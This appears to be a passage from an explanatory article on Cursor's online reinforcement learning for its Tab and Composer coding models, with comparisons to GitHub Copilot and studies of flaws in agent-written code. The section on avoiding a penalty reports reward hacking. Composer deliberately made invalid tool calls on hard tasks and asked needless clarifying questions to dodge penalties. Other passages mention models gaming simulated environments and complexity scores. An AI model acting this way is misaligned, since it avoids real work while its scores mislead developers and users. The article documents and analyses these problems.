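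Another possibility is to run and train the model on the user's own device, since Kongsilp's models are small enough for that. The complaint about the chilli would then never have to leave the device, but the model would have only one household to learn from.

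## Cursor: accepted suggestions and code that stays

Programmers who use Cursor's code editor can give feedback by pressing a key to accept a suggested edit, whereas a chatbot user who wants to correct an answer has to write a reply. When someone renames "price" to "net_price" on one line, Cursor's Tab model may suggest the same change further down the file. Pressing the Tab key makes the change, and Cursor counts the keypress as approval.

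### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor's Tab model runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, so in 2025 it handled over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains it on users' reactions. The model has to learn when to suggest nothing, because wrong suggestions distract people and even a perfect model couldn't always know what someone will do next.

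GitHub Copilot, a competing tool, had a separate filter for this. According to a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, the filter calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to hold back, so it used reinforcement learning. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, showing the suggestion earns on average

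0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

If a model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. When the user has a probability p of accepting a suggestion, the average reward for showing it is p − 0.25, so a model that maximises the reward will show it only if p is above 25%. A developer can choose any other threshold t by setting the reward to 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

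Cursor can't find out whether a user would have accepted a suggestion the model didn't show, which is the usual limitation of bandit feedback. The method therefore needs the model to behave somewhat randomly, so that it sometimes shows suggestions it would normally withhold.

The developer also has to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, so someone who spends 11 seconds checking a long suggestion would count as rejecting it. The team had too few real users to test the rule, so they had a language model score the suggestions instead.

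### A new version every two hours

The basic policy-update rule is reliable only if the data come from the version of the model that the developer is training. Suppose the model can make a short or a long suggestion in the same situation, and users accept the short one 50% of the time and the long one 60%. With the rewards above, the short suggestion gets an average reward of 0.25 and the long one 0.35. If the current model makes each suggestion half the time, the long one gets more reward in total, so training makes it more likely.

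But if the data come from an older version that made the short suggestion 80% of the time, the short one collects 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 and the long one only 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07. The same rule would then make the worse suggestion more likely. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline fixes this example, but not every case with more than two options. A developer can also reweight old data, much as search engines weight clicks by the chance that users saw a result, but the weights become more erratic the more the two versions differ.

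Each update therefore makes the existing data slightly out of date, so Cursor has to release the new version to get fresh data. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting the reactions for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, and the main benefit was fewer interruptions. If users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would now accept about 25 of 79, and rejections would fall from 75 to 54.

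GitHub achieved something similar without rewards from live users. To train the model behind Copilot's next edit suggestions, GitHub had a large reasoning model grade edits against written criteria. In A/B tests, the November 2025 release showed suggestions 24.5% less often, with a 26.5% higher acceptance rate, which implies about 4% fewer accepted suggestions. GitHub had also shortened the prompts and improved the training data, so the grader may not account for all of the change.

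### From single edits to an agent

Composer does larger jobs than Tab. If a user asks it to add discount codes to a shop's checkout page, it might read several files, run commands and edit the code in five places. Users can't judge all this with one keypress, so Cursor has to infer what they think of the work from what they do next.

Cursor retrains Composer on users' reactions in the five-hour cycle that Jackson and colleagues described in March 2026, so it can release several versions a day. Before each release, the company runs tests that include its own benchmark, CursorBench. Fresh data makes training less likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

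A/B tests of Composer 1.5 gave these results.

| Measure | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Agent's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time (latency) | −10.3% |

The improvements in users' reactions are small. If the figures are relative changes and users had complained after 10% of replies, they would now complain after about 9.7%. Cursor did not publish margins of error. The first two measures are also close to what the training probably rewarded, so they could have the same faults as that reward, just as OpenAI's A/B tests had the same faults as its thumbs ratings. Waiting time is more objective, but a faster agent may also annoy users less, so speed rather than better code could explain some of the fall in complaints.

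### Two ways to avoid a penalty

A reward of zero for showing nothing makes sense for Tab, because a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing. But Composer's users have asked it to do a task. If not doing the task earns zero and doing it badly earns a negative reward, the model can increase its reward by avoiding difficult work. Cursor found two cases of this.

Composer reads files and runs commands through structured instructions called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success gives a reward of 1 and failure gives −1. If Composer completes a task 20% of the time, a real attempt averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, whereas an invalid call in effect gives 0.

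Every penalised attempt makes similar attempts less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else, including broken calls. Broken calls can therefore become more likely, even though a discarded example cannot cause this by itself. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, a real attempt is the better choice again. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they noticed the problem.

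In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on its edits and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, such as asking whether a discount code applies before or after tax when the user hasn't said. But the reward never discouraged questions, so even after the user had answered, asking another could still be safer than making an edit.

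Cursor noticed this by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward to stop that rate from falling steeply. The company did not publish the new reward, but one way to stabilise the rate is to subtract from the reward for each question. With the rewards above, an edit that users would keep 45% of the time averages −0.1, so the model does better to ask a question, which earns 0. Subtracting 0.2 for each question would make the edit the better choice. Training on hearts had the opposite effect on Meta's chatbots, pushing them to ask fewer questions.

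Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier in live training but harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users notice that their work isn't done. The team therefore treats each case of reward hacking as a bug report. This is reasonable for failures that users can see or that the developer happens to monitor. Users could see the needless questions and the developer monitored them, but a security flaw may go unseen and unmonitored.

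### What simulated users leave out

Cursor's main argument for live training is that real users are hard to simulate. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano describes another problem with simulation, which is that models can sometimes tell that the computer is simulated and then try tricks to get a better reward.

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 18,000 sessions with coding agents, mostly Claude Code, that open-source developers had chosen to record. These sessions give an idea of what simulated users would have to reproduce. The most common specific request was for help understanding existing code, at 18.2% of prompts, compared with 12.1% for writing new code. In Claude Code sessions, users objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts. The most common type of user had a stable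 goal but corrected the details meticulously. Most benchmarks give the agent complete instructions at the start, so it can't learn from them how to deal with requirements that emerge along the way.

GitHub learned a similar lesson when it first trained its edit suggestions on pull requests, which are finished changes that programmers submit for review. The model tended not to edit unfinished code and often suggested nothing. Pull requests don't record abandoned edits or the order in which people made changes, and they contain almost no examples of when to suggest nothing. GitHub got better results after recording volunteers as they edited code.

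That solution also shows that developers can learn from real behaviour without retraining on it every few hours. Other researchers have used the SWE-chat sessions to build more realistic simulated users. Cursor still relies heavily on artificial tasks, and trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many of them as Composer 2. In some of these tasks, according to Cursor, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the program passes its tests. The tests check that the feature works, which a user may not do before accepting code.

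### Flaws that nobody rejects

Acceptance can be misleading even before any flaws appear. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that aiming for the highest acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions. A closing bracket is easy to accept but saves little work. GitHub therefore also began to count how many accepted characters stayed in the code. An early version trained with reinforcement learning instead produced long suggestions padded with comments, until GitHub added a penalty.

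Counting the code that users keep doesn't show whether it is safe. Baumann and colleagues used an automatic scanner to count new security flaws, and compared sessions by who wrote the code that the user finally saved to the project.

| Who wrote the saved code | Share of agent's code that users saved | New flaws per 1,000 lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human only | – | 0.12 |
| Human and agent | 55.9% | 0.15 |
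| Agent, at least 99% | 65.0% | 0.47 |

Users saved the largest share of the agent's code in the sessions with the most flaws per line. Differences between tasks may explain this, but Baumann and colleagues also suggest that users who leave everything to the agent may check its work less. If so, giving a model more reward whenever its code stayed would also reward flawed code that users hadn't checked carefully.

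In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 programming tasks in real projects, each in two versions that differed only in the security of similar code elsewhere in the project. The agents wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often when the similar code was insecure. Telling them to follow the existing style made the copying worse. A programmer may well accept such code because the flaw matches the style of the rest of the project.

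When asked to review their flawed code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. A developer could therefore run a separate review before rewarding an accepted edit. But the researchers asked only about code they knew to be flawed, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms such a review would raise.

Other flaws take longer to discover than Composer waits for its feedback, which currently arrives within an hour of most edits. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) traced problems in about 300,000 sets of changes by five AI tools, including Cursor. One popular project took 42 days to fix a call that used an undefined variable and crashed when it ran. Of the problems the researchers tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code, some more than nine months after they were introduced. A reward for edits that stay would count these as successes.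 About one in seven of the problems in a sample was a false alarm, and most were matters of tidiness. The tools fixed slightly more tidiness problems than they introduced, but introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed.

The delay can distort training. Suppose, as an invented example, that users keep 90% of quick edits but only 86% of edits that add safety checks, because the checks make the code longer. Training on kept edits then favours the quick ones. But if one quick edit in fifty later causes damage equal to the value of ten kept edits, the average quick edit is worth only 0.90 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.70 kept edits, less than the 0.86 for edits that add safety checks.

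Maintenance work can also build up across a whole project. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The adopters added about three to five times as much code in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both increases lasted. Much of the rise in warnings came from having more code. The projects adopted Cursor before it began retraining Composer on live feedback, so the retraining did not cause these problems, though its rewards could miss them.

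Evidence from individual changes is more favourable to Cursor. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that programmers reversed 11.4% of Cursor's accepted pull requests within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of those by humans. A suspicious security pattern appeared in 1.6% of Cursor's pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. These were changes to popular public projects, where other people often review code before accepting it. Users may also have given the agents easier tasks. The results are compatible with those of He and colleagues, because a tool that makes no more mistakes per change can still leave a project with more problems if it helps people make many more changes.

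Cursor could add automatic checks for complexity or security to its reward, but the model could learn to exploit those too. Jackson and colleagues mention models that split code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score. Waiting several months before rewarding an edit would reveal more flaws, but by then Cursor would have replaced the model hundreds of times.

### Longer tasks and a new owner

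Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours before the user returns. Feedback will then be less frequent but "crisper", because the user will judge a complete result rather than a single edit. Someone who tries the finished discount codes can tell whether the price is right, which is hard to judge from one changed line.

A single judgment of hours of work is also harder to learn from. If the agent made 40 edits and the discount is wrong, the user's complaint may not be enough to tell which edit caused the error. If a task takes longer than the five-hour cycle, the feedback will be about a version that Cursor has already replaced. The company says it is adapting its method to these longer tasks.

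Users' verdicts will be clearer only if they check the results. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, describes checking as the biggest bottleneck now that programmers run several agents in parallel. A busy user might accept five finished tasks after testing only one of them.

After describing these methods, Cursor trained the general-purpose model Grok 4.5 with SpaceX's AI division (Engadget, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, 2026), and SpaceX then bought the company. Cursor said the deal gave it access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips, which would let it build stronger models that cost less to run. At the end of November, SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build but kept the software that lets the models work as agents (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

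It is unclear whether Tab and Composer still learn from users every few hours. More computing power would make retraining cheaper, but it would not help users spot flaws. The purchase also gives customers a new reason to care where their code goes. They can turn on Privacy Mode to keep it out of training, but The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that some of Cursor's own engineers were worried about where customers' code was going before the deal closed.
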